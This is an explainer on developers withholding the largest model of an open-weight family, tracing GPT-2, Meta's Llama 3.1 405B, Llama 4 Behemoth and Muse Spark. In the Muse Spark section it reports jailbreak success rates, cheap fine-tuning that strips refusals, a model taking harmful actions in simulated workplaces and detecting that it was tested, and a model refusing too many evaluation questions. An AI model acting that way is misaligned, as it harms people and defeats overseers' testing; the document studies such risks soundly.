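# Keeping the largest model of an open-weight family closed

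## What it means to keep the largest model closed

Some developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, let anyone download their small and medium models for free but keep the largest one on their own servers or never release it. Meta, Alibaba, Mistral, Google and OpenAI have each done a version of this. One explanation is that the largest model is the most dangerous and should stay under its developer's control. Another, which is compatible with the first, is that the largest model is the one customers will pay for.

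### Weights, sizes and families

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. What the model learns is stored in its weights, or parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts until the predictions are good. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters, while Qwen3.8, whose weights Alibaba released in August 2026, has 2.4 trillion.

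An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence then allows. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model and change it, which is why *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report on the governance of open models, treats the weights as the part that matters most for risk. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves the stronger term "open source" for weights that come with the training data and code, so that others can replicate and study the model. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none supplied the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

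Many large models now use a mixture of experts, so they have both a total and an active parameter count. Such a model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Qwen3.8 has 512 experts and uses eleven per token, according to *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Of its 2.4 trillion total parameters, 95 billion (about 4%) are active at a time. The total determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count determines roughly how much arithmetic it does per token.

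Size alone does not put a model out of reach of private users. Muse Spark Open, whose weights Meta published in October 2026, has 816 billion total parameters and 42 billion active ones. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running it on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. The two machines have to hold all the weights, but they read only a small fraction of them for each token.

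A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer presents as a single generation, or builds from shared methods and data. A model's size tier is its place in the family by parameter count, such as small, medium, or "Max", Alibaba's label for its largest. The flagship is the most capable model a developer offers at a given time, which is often but not necessarily the largest.

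### Why nobody can recall a release

Most people use large models through an API, which sends their text to the developer's servers and returns the answer. The developer can watch what customers ask, refuse some requests, ban an account, or switch the model off. The developer loses this control once the weights are public. There is "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it, because people can copy the file and pass it on indefinitely.

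A user who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples. Fine-tuning can cheaply remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model, and users sometimes weaken these safeguards by accident. A licence is not much of a barrier to misuse either. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models.

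A developer that keeps a model closed can still release its weights later, but it can't undo a release. This is a reason to wait when the danger is unclear, though waiting also prevents whatever good people would have done with the model in the meantime.

### Ways of withholding a model

"Closed" covers several arrangements, and they differ in what they keep from whom.

Sometimes the developer announces a model but never lets outsiders use it. The usual example is Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta presented in 2025 as the largest of its generation. Outsiders have only the developer's account of what such a model can do.

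More often the developer sells access to the model through its own servers without releasing the weights, which makes the model API-only. Alibaba split its Qwen family this way early on. It released the weights of Qwen2.5-72B but offered the larger Qwen2.5-Max only through its own services, as 华尔街见闻 recounts. The public can still use an API-only model's capabilities, so how much safety this arrangement adds depends on how well the developer screens requests.

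A developer can also publish the weights under a restrictive licence. Meta released Muse Spark Open on what it calls "limited commercial terms", which let many developers use it for free, and Alibaba wrote its own commercial licence for Qwen3.8. Such terms can stop a law-abiding competitor from building a business on the model, but they do very little for safety, because a criminal has the same file as everyone else and can ignore the licence.

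A closed model may also have a different name from its open relatives. Google sells Gemini and gives away Gemma, and OpenAI sells its GPT models and has published gpt-oss. If a developer builds both lines from shared methods and data, it makes sense to treat them as closed and open tiers of one family, even though, strictly speaking, no size of a line like Gemma is missing.

A developer can also withhold by date, opening an older version and keeping the newest one closed, whatever their sizes. When Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September 2026, it would not say whether it would open the weights (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Six weeks later it opened the weights of the older version 1.2 (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). Three days before that release, Meta had launched a more capable series built on larger base models,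 which it offers only through its API and its coding tool (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Meta was thus withholding by date and by size in the same week. Opening only older versions delays the spread of a capability, whereas never opening the largest models could in principle prevent it.

### The precedent of GPT-2

The best-documented early case is GPT-2, which OpenAI restricted by both size and date. When OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019, it published only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributes the decision to concerns that people might use the full model to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to allow time for a discussion about publication.

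OpenAI released the four sizes in ascending order: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and the full 1.5 billion in November. (Its earliest posts put the three smaller ones at 117, 345 and 762 million.) *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the episode, calls this a "staged release" and describes it as though it had been the plan throughout. But in the February announcement, OpenAI committed only to withholding the trained model and discussing the strategy again in six months. It adopted the staged release in May, as MIT Technology Review reported that August.

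In the intervals OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse and shared the larger models with four research partners under legal agreements. OpenAI published its findings with the last release:

- Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text on a ten-point scale. The 355-million model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI gave the small last step as a reason to go ahead.
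- A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies.
- OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output. In August OpenAI had written that a usable detector would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% or more.
- OpenAI had seen talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code for it and "no strong evidence of misuse".

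It is hard to tell from this whether the delay did any good. Misuse could have been absent because the nine months gave people time to prepare, or because the model was never very dangerous. And the monitoring covered public forums, where the most skilled groups would be unlikely to appear, as Solaiman and colleagues concede.

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Hugging Face, AI21 Labs and the academic team behind GROVER, a similar model, all withheld their larger versions, and in August OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet released a model of GPT-2's full size. Then a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer a workable strategy, because motivated people could reproduce the large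 model from what OpenAI had already described and released.

### Three premises of the safety case

A developer might justify keeping its largest model closed by citing the risk of dangerous capabilities. These are abilities that could substantially help someone cause severe harm, such as by building a biological weapon or carrying out a major cyberattack. Keeping the model closed reduces that risk only if three things are true.

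1. The withheld model has dangerous capabilities that the released sizes lack.
2. The released models do not acquire those capabilities from it.
3. No equally capable open model is available, and none soon will be.

Keeping the largest model closed protects nobody if a medium model can already do the same damage. Özcan and colleagues regard parameter count as an imperfect proxy for risk because substantially larger models are often, but not always, more capable. The comparison should also be of dangerous capabilities, not general capability. Meta reports that its larger Muse Wonder Full handles unfamiliar tasks better than the trend for Muse Spark 1.3 would predict, and credits the larger base model. This is a real effect of scale, but Meta measured it with personal assistants in mind, so the gap may not be as wide for weapons or hacking.

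Measurement could settle the matter. Several developers now publish a safety framework, a set of rules linking measured dangerous capabilities to release decisions, and Meta states that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds in its own. This is some evidence that the open model is safe to release, but the first premise is about the difference between the two models, and Meta's statement is not evidence that the closed one is unsafe to release.

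The second premise can fail because of distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one, as they often do. If dangerous capabilities transfer along with the useful ones, releasing the small model makes them available even though the large model's weights stay closed.

The third premise concerns marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. One developer's caution does little to limit this risk if another developer is less cautious. The web edition of *Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, gives an example from 2025. Anthropic, which does not publish its models' weights, had flagged Claude Opus 4 as potentially carrying a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Within weeks DeepSeek updated its open-weight R1, which scored higher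 than Opus 4 on aggregate benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not test for weapons, so the comparison does not prove that R1 was as dangerous, but it shows how quickly the premise can come into doubt. The premise can also be partly true. If an equal open model appears four months later, keeping the first model closed has delayed open access to that capability by four months. That delay may be very useful to people fixing software flaws but of little use to people who needed a permanent barrier.

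All of this assumes that closed weights stay closed. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only as a hosted service, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Motive and effect

The premises do not include the developer's reason for closing the model, so whether closure reduces risk is a separate question from whether the developer intended it to. If the premises hold, a company that thinks only of revenue still keeps a dangerous capability out of circulation by closing its model. But closure does not reduce risk, however good the company's intentions, if an equally capable model can be downloaded for free.

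Motives are also difficult to establish from outside. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers called the GPT-2 decision a smart precaution and others called it a publicity stunt, but that argument could not have settled whether the full model was dangerous. Developers themselves give mixed reasons. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, has cited both security and performance as reasons Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology.

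A developer's motive for closing a model helps predict what it will do next. A company that closed the model to protect sales has reason to open it once doing so would earn more, for instance by drawing customers to its other products, even if the model's capabilities haven't changed. A company that closed the same model because of a dangerous test result would have to explain why that danger no longer ruled out release.

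As of early December 2026, Alibaba, Meta and Mistral have all opened very large models since August, while Meta keeps its more capable Muse Wonder series closed. The strongest open-weight model on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It matched a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier, by the reckoning of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

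## Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Behemoth

In July 2024, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, the biggest model it had built. In April 2025, it announced a successor almost five times that size, Llama 4 Behemoth, but published only the two smaller models of the new generation. Most of what outsiders know about Behemoth's fate comes from unnamed employees, who complained that the model was disappointing, so it may be a less clear case of keeping the largest size closed than it appears.

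### Opening the largest model in 2024

On 23 July 2024, Meta released all three sizes of Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) presents the 405B as probably the largest and most capable openly available model in the world, and competitive with closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens, using over 16,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. The model uses all 405 billion parameters on every token. Meta chose this simpler design over a mixture of experts to keep training stable.

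Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a letter on the benefits of "open source" AI, by which Meta means open weights. Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) summarizes his argument that openness is good for developers, Meta and the world. In Meta's summary, openness benefits the public by giving more people access to AI, keeping power from concentrating in a few hands, and spreading the technology more evenly and safely.

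Meta said that openness was good for the company, so it did not present the release as a sacrifice. It wanted open models to become the industry standard, and more than 25 partners, including Amazon's cloud business, NVIDIA and Google Cloud, were ready to offer services for Llama on the first day.

Meta also changed its licence so that developers could use Llama's outputs to improve other models. The licence requires anyone who distributes a model improved in this way to begin its name with "Llama". This permission made the 405B useful to people who could not afford to run it for long. Meta admitted that a model of this size was challenging for the average developer, and suggested distilling it into smaller models as one of its best uses.

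### The risk tests Meta cited

Before releasing the 405B, Meta studied whether the model would help people plan or carry out attacks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical paper on the family, describes two studies that measured this marginal risk by comparing people who had the model with people who had only the internet.

The first study was about hacking. Sixty-two volunteers from inside Meta, half experienced in offensive security and half novices, attempted a simulated attack with only internet access. They then attempted a different attack of similar difficulty with help from the 405B. Neither group did significantly better with the model. Everyone did the unaided attempt first, so practice should, if anything, have made the model look more helpful than it was. But with only 31 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small benefit.

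In the second study, teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack, including how to acquire, produce, weaponize and deliver the agent. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience. The control teams had only the internet. The other teams also had a Llama 3 model with web search, a searchable store of hundreds of relevant scientific papers, and tools for running code. Experts scored the plans on criteria such as scientific accuracy, detail and probability of success. The teams with Llama did not score significantly higher, either overall or when the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models were considered separately. Meta concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

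The Center for AI Policy's *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024) criticizes Meta's work as "a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system" because, as far as the group could tell, Meta had tested only the version it had trained to refuse harmful requests. The group notes that researchers had removed such training from Llama 2 for $200.

This objection is serious, because a model's refusal to help with a weapon is little evidence of what it could do once somebody has removed the refusals. But the objection doesn't apply to all of Meta's results. In a test of autonomous hacking, the 405B did try to attack a vulnerable machine, and it never got in across 23 runs.

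Whatever the quality of its tests, Meta checked its largest model for danger in 2024, reported finding no meaningful increase in risk, and published the weights, without treating the model's size as a reason to withhold them.

### Behemoth as Meta described it

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick and previewed Behemoth. All three are mixture-of-experts models. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) gives their sizes, which the table lists alongside the 405B's.

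| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Experts | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | none | July 2024 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 17 billion | 16 | April 2025 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 17 billion | 128 | April 2025 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | nearly 2 trillion | 288 billion | 16 | no |

Behemoth would have needed about five times as much memory as the 405B but, judging by the active parameters, roughly 30% less arithmetic per token. Scout and Maverick are much easier to run. Scout fits on a single H100 chip if the user compresses its weights to four bits each, and Maverick fits on a single server.

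Meta called Behemoth its most powerful model yet and used it as a teacher for the smaller models. It said Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks. Meta said it was not releasing Behemoth because the model was still training. It did not say in the announcement that Behemoth was dangerous, and it restated its belief that openness is good for developers, the company and the world.

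Outsiders had no way to check Behemoth's scores, and Meta's presentation of Maverick in the same launch gives some reason for caution. Meta advertised a high score for Maverick on LMArena, a popular chatbot leaderboard. The announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", but the leaderboard's operators later said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta had optimised the version it submitted to do well there. People could download the public version of Maverick, unlike Behemoth, and see the difference for themselves.

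In the announcement, Meta also said that post-training a model with two trillion parameters forced it to overhaul its methods. It threw out 95% of the examples it had collected for supervised fine-tuning, compared with about half for the smaller models, to focus on quality. It also rebuilt its system for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training reinforces the successful attempts. The old system had to hold every model involved in memory together. The new one could place them on separate groups of chips, which Meta says made training about ten times as efficient. Meta presented this work as a success, and the announcement doesn't cover what went wrong afterwards.

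### What unnamed staff told reporters

Dow Jones' *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (2025), a Wall Street Journal story from May 2025, cites people familiar with the matter who said Meta had first planned internally to release Behemoth in April, in time for its AI developer conference. They said Meta moved the target to June and then to the autumn or later.

The Journal's sources gave performance as the reason. Engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly, and some staff doubted that it improved enough on earlier versions to justify a release. Engineers and researchers also worried that it would not live up to Meta's public claims about it. The sources mentioned "training challenges" but did not say what these were. Senior executives blamed the team that had built Llama 4, and Meta was considering replacing some of its managers. A spokesman declined to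 comment.

Several other outlets carried the story, but they add little independent support. Babu (2025), in *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model, WSJ reports*, summarised the Journal's report for Reuters and got no immediate reply from Meta. Nusca (2025), in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, pointed out that Meta had never publicly committed to a date. Outsiders therefore know even about the delay only from the Journal's sources.

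In June 2025 Meta invested billions of dollars in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new Superintelligence Lab. The New York Times reported in July that a small group of the lab's senior members, including Wang, had discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model in its place. They were discussing a replacement for Behemoth, not whether to sell access to it through an API. OODA Loop's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Lab Is Discussing Major A.I. Strategy Changes* reproduces the opening of the Times report, which cites two people with knowledge of the matter.

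BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness* relays further Times reporting that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because it performed poorly in internal tests, and that testing stopped once the new lab started work. If that is right, the reason Meta gave in April, that the model was still training, no longer applied.

Meta's official position was that nothing had changed. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that the company would keep releasing leading open models and that it had never released everything it developed. Both statements are compatible with the Times report, because the lab had only discussed the change and Zuckerberg would still have had to approve it.

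### Zuckerberg's reasons in July 2025

Two weeks later, on 30 July, Zuckerberg himself addressed openness in a letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, which argues that everyone should have a highly capable AI of their own. He wrote that superintelligence will raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta will have to be careful about what it chooses to open source, but that it should still aim to empower people as much as possible. In Fortune, Nolan's *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’* (2025) interpreted the letter as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back its openness.

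That afternoon, on Meta's call with investors, a JPMorgan analyst asked whether Zuckerberg's thinking on open source had changed as Meta pursued superintelligence and greater returns on its spending. According to the transcript, Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Zuckerberg said it had not particularly changed, since Meta had always opened some models and kept others closed. He expected Meta to keep releasing leading open models, but he also described two trends relevant to deciding which models to open.

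One was that models were becoming too big for many other people to use, which made Meta wonder whether sharing them was useful or was "primarily helping competitors". The other was that a different set of safety concerns would arise as AI approached real superintelligence.

Zuckerberg spoke of the first trend as already under way. The safety concern applied to a later stage, because Meta defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. He thought this was in sight, but according to his employees, Behemoth was barely an improvement on earlier Llama models. Although he did not name Behemoth in the letter or in this answer, the concern about size fits it much better than the concern about superintelligence.

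The argument from size is roughly that if only a handful of companies have the hardware to run a model, only they benefit directly when its developer gives it away, and several of them are the developer's rivals. Meta had released the 405B a year earlier even though it knew most developers would struggle to run it. To address this, it lined up cloud companies to host the model and let people train smaller models on its outputs.

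Meta got the 405B to run on a single server by storing each parameter in 8 bits, which takes about 405 gigabytes. At the same precision, Behemoth would take nearly 2,000 gigabytes and need several such servers. Most individuals couldn't run it, but a cloud company could. Alibaba's open Qwen3.8 is even larger.

Meta's view of who would benefit had changed more. In 2024 it had advertised being able to use Llama's outputs to improve other models as an advantage of the release. A rival could use an open Behemoth in the same way, and by July 2025 Zuckerberg saw helping competitors as a drawback.

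Meta did not yet have model sales to protect. Advertising in its apps brought in $46.6 billion of the quarter's $47.5 billion in revenue, and Susan Li, the finance chief, told investors she did not expect generative AI to contribute meaningfully that year or the next. But Meta planned capital expenditures of $66 billion to $72 billion in 2025, much of it on AI, and a company gives up more when it hands competitors a model that was expensive to develop.

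### What became of Behemoth

By late summer the press was describing Behemoth as abandoned. eMarketer's *Meta splits AI division, cancels frontier model, and braces for departures* cites the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes for the claim that Meta had scrapped the model after underwhelming early tests. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, stated as fact that Meta had abandoned it and that Wang's team had started over. The newsletter SemiAnalysis called Behemoth an "epic fail" in *Meta Superintelligence*.

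These accounts agree with one another, but they are second-hand and are not an announcement by Meta that it had cancelled the model. *The Llama 4 Herd*, a technical survey from January 2026, lists Scout and Maverick as open-weight releases and Behemoth only as a teacher model that Meta had previewed. Meta very likely shelved Behemoth, but when and why it did so is much less certain.

According to unnamed people in Newsio's *From Llamas to Avocados* (December 2025), the poor reception of Llama 4 was a significant reason for Zuckerberg's broader change of strategy. It also led him to take the AI division away from Chris Cox, Meta's longtime chief product officer. Bloomberg's *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (December 2025) reports that Zuckerberg was focusing the company on a model, codenamed Avocado, that customers would pay to use. People familiar with the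 plans said that Meta might keep it closed so that it could sell access.

The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado* summarises more of Bloomberg's reporting. Support for openness inside Meta had weakened after Llama 4's disappointing performance. Meta was also reportedly using several outside open-weight models to train Avocado, including Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen. If so, Meta was doing what Zuckerberg had warned about in July, a large company using its competitors' open models to build its own product.

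### Why Behemoth is weak evidence of withholding for safety

If Meta had held Behemoth back because it was dangerous, it could have said so using its safety framework, which rates models as moderate, high or critical risk according to whether they could bring about certain outcomes. The forum post *Meta Frontier AI Framework* lists the spread of high-impact biological weapons among highly skilled people as one of these outcomes. When the press reported that Behemoth was not good enough to release, Meta had a strong incentive to reply that the model was too powerful to release, which would have been less embarrassing, but it declined to comment.

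This is an argument from silence, and unnamed sources leave considerable doubt. Most of the story comes from two newspaper reports, so repetition by other outlets should not add much confidence. The people who talked to reporters may also have had their own interests. Executives were blaming the Llama 4 team while jobs were at stake, and a new lab that wants to start again has reason to think poorly of the model it inherited. An engineer who knows that the test scores are bad may not know what else Zuckerberg is considering, so the company's leaders could have had a safety concern that never reached the press.

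Even so, Meta's later actions fit the reports of weak performance. It brought in new leaders for its AI work and had a different team build its next models. Meta would have had less reason to take such expensive steps if the model had performed well but seemed risky.

The reports give even less information about whether Behemoth was dangerous. The staff were comparing it with earlier Llama models and with Meta's advertising. A model could fall short of both and still be better than Maverick at, say, finding flaws in software, and outsiders never got to test the two side by side.

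We also can't infer from Behemoth what Meta would have done with a very large model it was proud of. Discussions in the new lab suggest that some of its leaders would have closed such a model, and reports about Avocado suggest that they wanted to sell it. Meta kept its next flagship, Muse Spark, closed when it launched in April 2026.

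## Muse Spark: closed in April 2026, opened in October

Muse Spark fits the safety explanation better than Behemoth does. Meta kept the weights closed when it launched the model in April 2026, and reported that, without safeguards, the model might substantially help people make chemical or biological weapons. In October Meta published the weights of a later version. Meta had explained the April risk rating at length, but it said much less about why the October model's weights were safe to publish.

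### Six months of releases

Muse Spark was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Alexandr Wang leads. Meta launched it on 8 April inside its chat assistant, Meta AI. Fortune (2026) described it as mainly an in-house tool, "at least for the moment".

Meta then widened access in steps. With version 1.1, it let outside developers use the model through an API and connect it to other software, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*. Version 1.2 followed in August.

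On 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that runs on consumer hardware. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026) describes it as distilled from Muse Spark and gives its licence as Apache 2.0, which imposes few conditions. In *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta rates the model's chemical and biological risk as "moderate or lower", the lowest of its three ratings. For a little over nine weeks, the small model in Meta's new family was open while the larger Muse Spark remained closed.

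Meta presented this split as temporary. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that on the day Meta released Glimmer, it also promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks. Before it did, it launched two newer closed models, Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder. Meta says that Muse Wonder matches ChatGPT and Claude. According to Constantin's *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (2026), Meta did not say at the launch what it would do with the weights. Three days after that launch, Meta released Muse Spark Open, which it built from version 1.2.

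| Date in 2026 | Model | How Meta offered it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed, in Meta's own products |
| Between April and August | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed, with an API |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed at first |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer (30 billion parameters) | Open weights, Apache 2.0 licence |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed, no decision announced |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Closed |
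| 15 October | Muse Spark Open (816 billion parameters, 42 billion active) | Open weights, Meta's own licence |

Muse Spark Open was the largest model Meta had ever opened, with about twice the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, but it was no longer Meta's best model. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, describes the arrangement accurately.

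The licence is stricter than Glimmer's. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports that developers can adapt the model or build it into their own software for free. But a company that sells it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. This requirement partly answers Zuckerberg's worry of July 2025 that sharing very large models mainly helps competitors, because the companies best equipped to host such a model must negotiate with Meta. The licence also forbids military and critical-infrastructure uses.

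### What Meta tested before the April launch

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, covers three kinds of catastrophic risk: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI. For some tests, Meta used a "helpful-only" version of the model that had not been trained to refuse requests. This is an improvement on 2024, when the Center for AI Policy complained that Meta had tested only the version of Llama 3.1 trained to refuse.

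Many of the chemical and biological tests measured "dual-use" skills, which are useful in both legitimate science and weapons work. These tests included questions about viruses and human pathogens, finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and longer tasks in which the model designed DNA or programmed laboratory equipment. Muse Spark performed roughly as well on them as other companies' closed models. It scored 49.7 on a virology test, compared with 49.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 46.9 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but was clearly worse than both at using biological design software. Meta could not score Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because it refused too many of the questions.

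Other tests, which Meta calls "bottleneck" tests, dealt directly with weapons. They cover difficult steps in acquiring, producing and delivering a chemical or biological agent, or in carrying out an attack. In these tests, Meta compared Muse Spark with three open models it did not name.

| Bottleneck test | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
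| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" before safeguards because it could not rule out that the model, deployed without them, would substantially contribute to a chemical or biological catastrophe. Its reasons were that the model was well above human experts in biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and that the bottleneck tests gave direct evidence of skills an attacker could use.

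The high-risk rating does not prove that the model is dangerous. Meta designed the tests to rule out danger, so a model that does well on them is rated high risk until other evidence shows otherwise. The tests also measured the model alone, whereas Meta's 2024 comparison of teams with and without Llama came closer to measuring whether a model would help a real attacker.

The comparison with open models matters more for the decision to withhold. In April anyone could already download model A, which did slightly better than Muse Spark on the biological test, equally well on the test of carrying out an attack, and somewhat worse on the chemical test. If these scores can be taken at face value, keeping Muse Spark closed denied a would-be attacker little that model A did not already offer. Meta's own results support the first premise of the safety case, that the withheld model has dangerous capabilities,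 but undermine the third, that no comparable open model exists.

Meta rated the risk from hacking as moderate or lower because Muse Spark was weak at carrying out long attacks by itself. It solved 65.4% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, on the first attempt, compared with 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. In another test, it solved none of the ten more realistic scenarios. Meta also rated the loss-of-control risk as moderate or lower. Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7% of the time in one set of simulated workplaces, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did, but Meta judged that it lacked the skills to turn such behaviour into a catastrophe.

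Muse Spark often detected that it was being tested. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that it did so at a higher rate than any other model the group had seen. Meta later found that this awareness affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities. That is reassuring about the weapons scores, although Meta acknowledges that a sophisticated enough model could make its results look credible.

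### Safeguards that only work on Meta's servers

Meta could still put a "high risk" model into its products if safeguards reduced the remaining risk to moderate or lower, and Meta said they did. Some of these safeguards are in the weights. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) mentions filtering the model's training data and training the model to understand why some answers are unsafe. Any copy of the weights includes the effects of both, although a user with the weights can train the refusals away.

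The rest work only when Meta runs the model, so they don't apply to a copy that someone runs on their own computers. Meta describes a system that rejects dangerous requests, mechanisms to deter people who keep trying, and monitoring that looks for suspicious patterns in a user's activity over a long period. It withholds the details to avoid helping people get around these measures.

The report's best safety scores are for this complete system. It refused or answered safely 98.0% of the time on BioTIER, a test of requests that could help with biological weapons, and 99.4% of the time on a similar test about chemical agents. These figures don't measure how often the model would refuse if someone ran the weights without the rest of the system.

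For some attacks, Meta reports results for both the bare model and Meta AI. Testers who tried to trick the model into helping with cyber misuse succeeded 9.0% of the time against the bare model and 8.2% against Meta AI, so most of the resistance to these attacks came from the model's training. The training was less effective against prohibited requests in general. An automated attacker that adapted its approach over several turns of conversation succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 31.7% against Claude Opus 4.6.

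Meta could also correct mistakes in the closed model. Outside testers found a handful of ways to get past the safeguards, and Meta blocked most of them in Meta AI before the launch. With open weights, Meta could publish a corrected model but could not make anyone switch to it.

Meta says in the report that it did not test what would happen if someone deliberately fine-tuned the model for harm, because it assumed that users would not have the weights. It also put off a full assessment of whether Muse Spark could help experts create biological weapons with capabilities beyond known ones, because the launch did not include an API. These omissions matter for the October release because Meta's conclusion that the risk was acceptable applied only to a closed Muse Spark, and it did not test whether an open one would be too dangerous.

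This makes it hard to infer Meta's motive from the rating. Meta's safety argument depended on closed weights, but the report assumes a closed launch and assesses whether it is safe. Meta also had other reasons for a closed launch. Bloomberg had reported four months earlier that the company might keep its next model closed to sell access. The danger may have been the deciding reason, or it may have been one more reason to do what Meta already wanted.

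### Meta's three frameworks

Meta has cited three safety frameworks since the start of 2025. The first was the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, and the second was the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which lists the changes from the first.

| | Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Advanced AI Scaling Framework (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models | Those with comparatively high capabilities in a risk area, or trained with at least 10^26 operations |
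| Main standard for a high or critical rating | The model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | The model would "substantially contribute to" one |
| Measure for moderate or lower risk | Release | Deploy |
| Measure for high risk | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Measure for critical risk | Stop | Develop with mitigations |

Neither version uses the number of parameters. The figure of 10^26 operations measures training compute, which tends to be higher for larger models but also depends on how long the developer trains them. This figure only determines which models Meta must assess. The rating depends on what the model can do, so a small model could in principle get a higher rating than a much larger one.

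Meta dated the second version 7 April 2026, the day before it launched Muse Spark, which it rated high risk before safeguards. The first version's headline measure for that rating was "Do not release". The revision loosened the rules at what looks like a convenient time, but it also broadened the upper risk categories. A model now has to contribute substantially to a catastrophe rather than be the one thing that makes it possible, so more models should qualify. Meta might not have rated Muse Spark high risk by the older standard, in which case the older rules would not have stopped the launch either.

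For open weights, the second framework adds several requirements:

- Meta must assume that attackers can change the model's behaviour by training it further. For a closed model it assumes only that they can send clever requests.
- If it is considering releasing the weights, it must train the model in the dangerous subject itself, to estimate the most that an attacker could get out of it.
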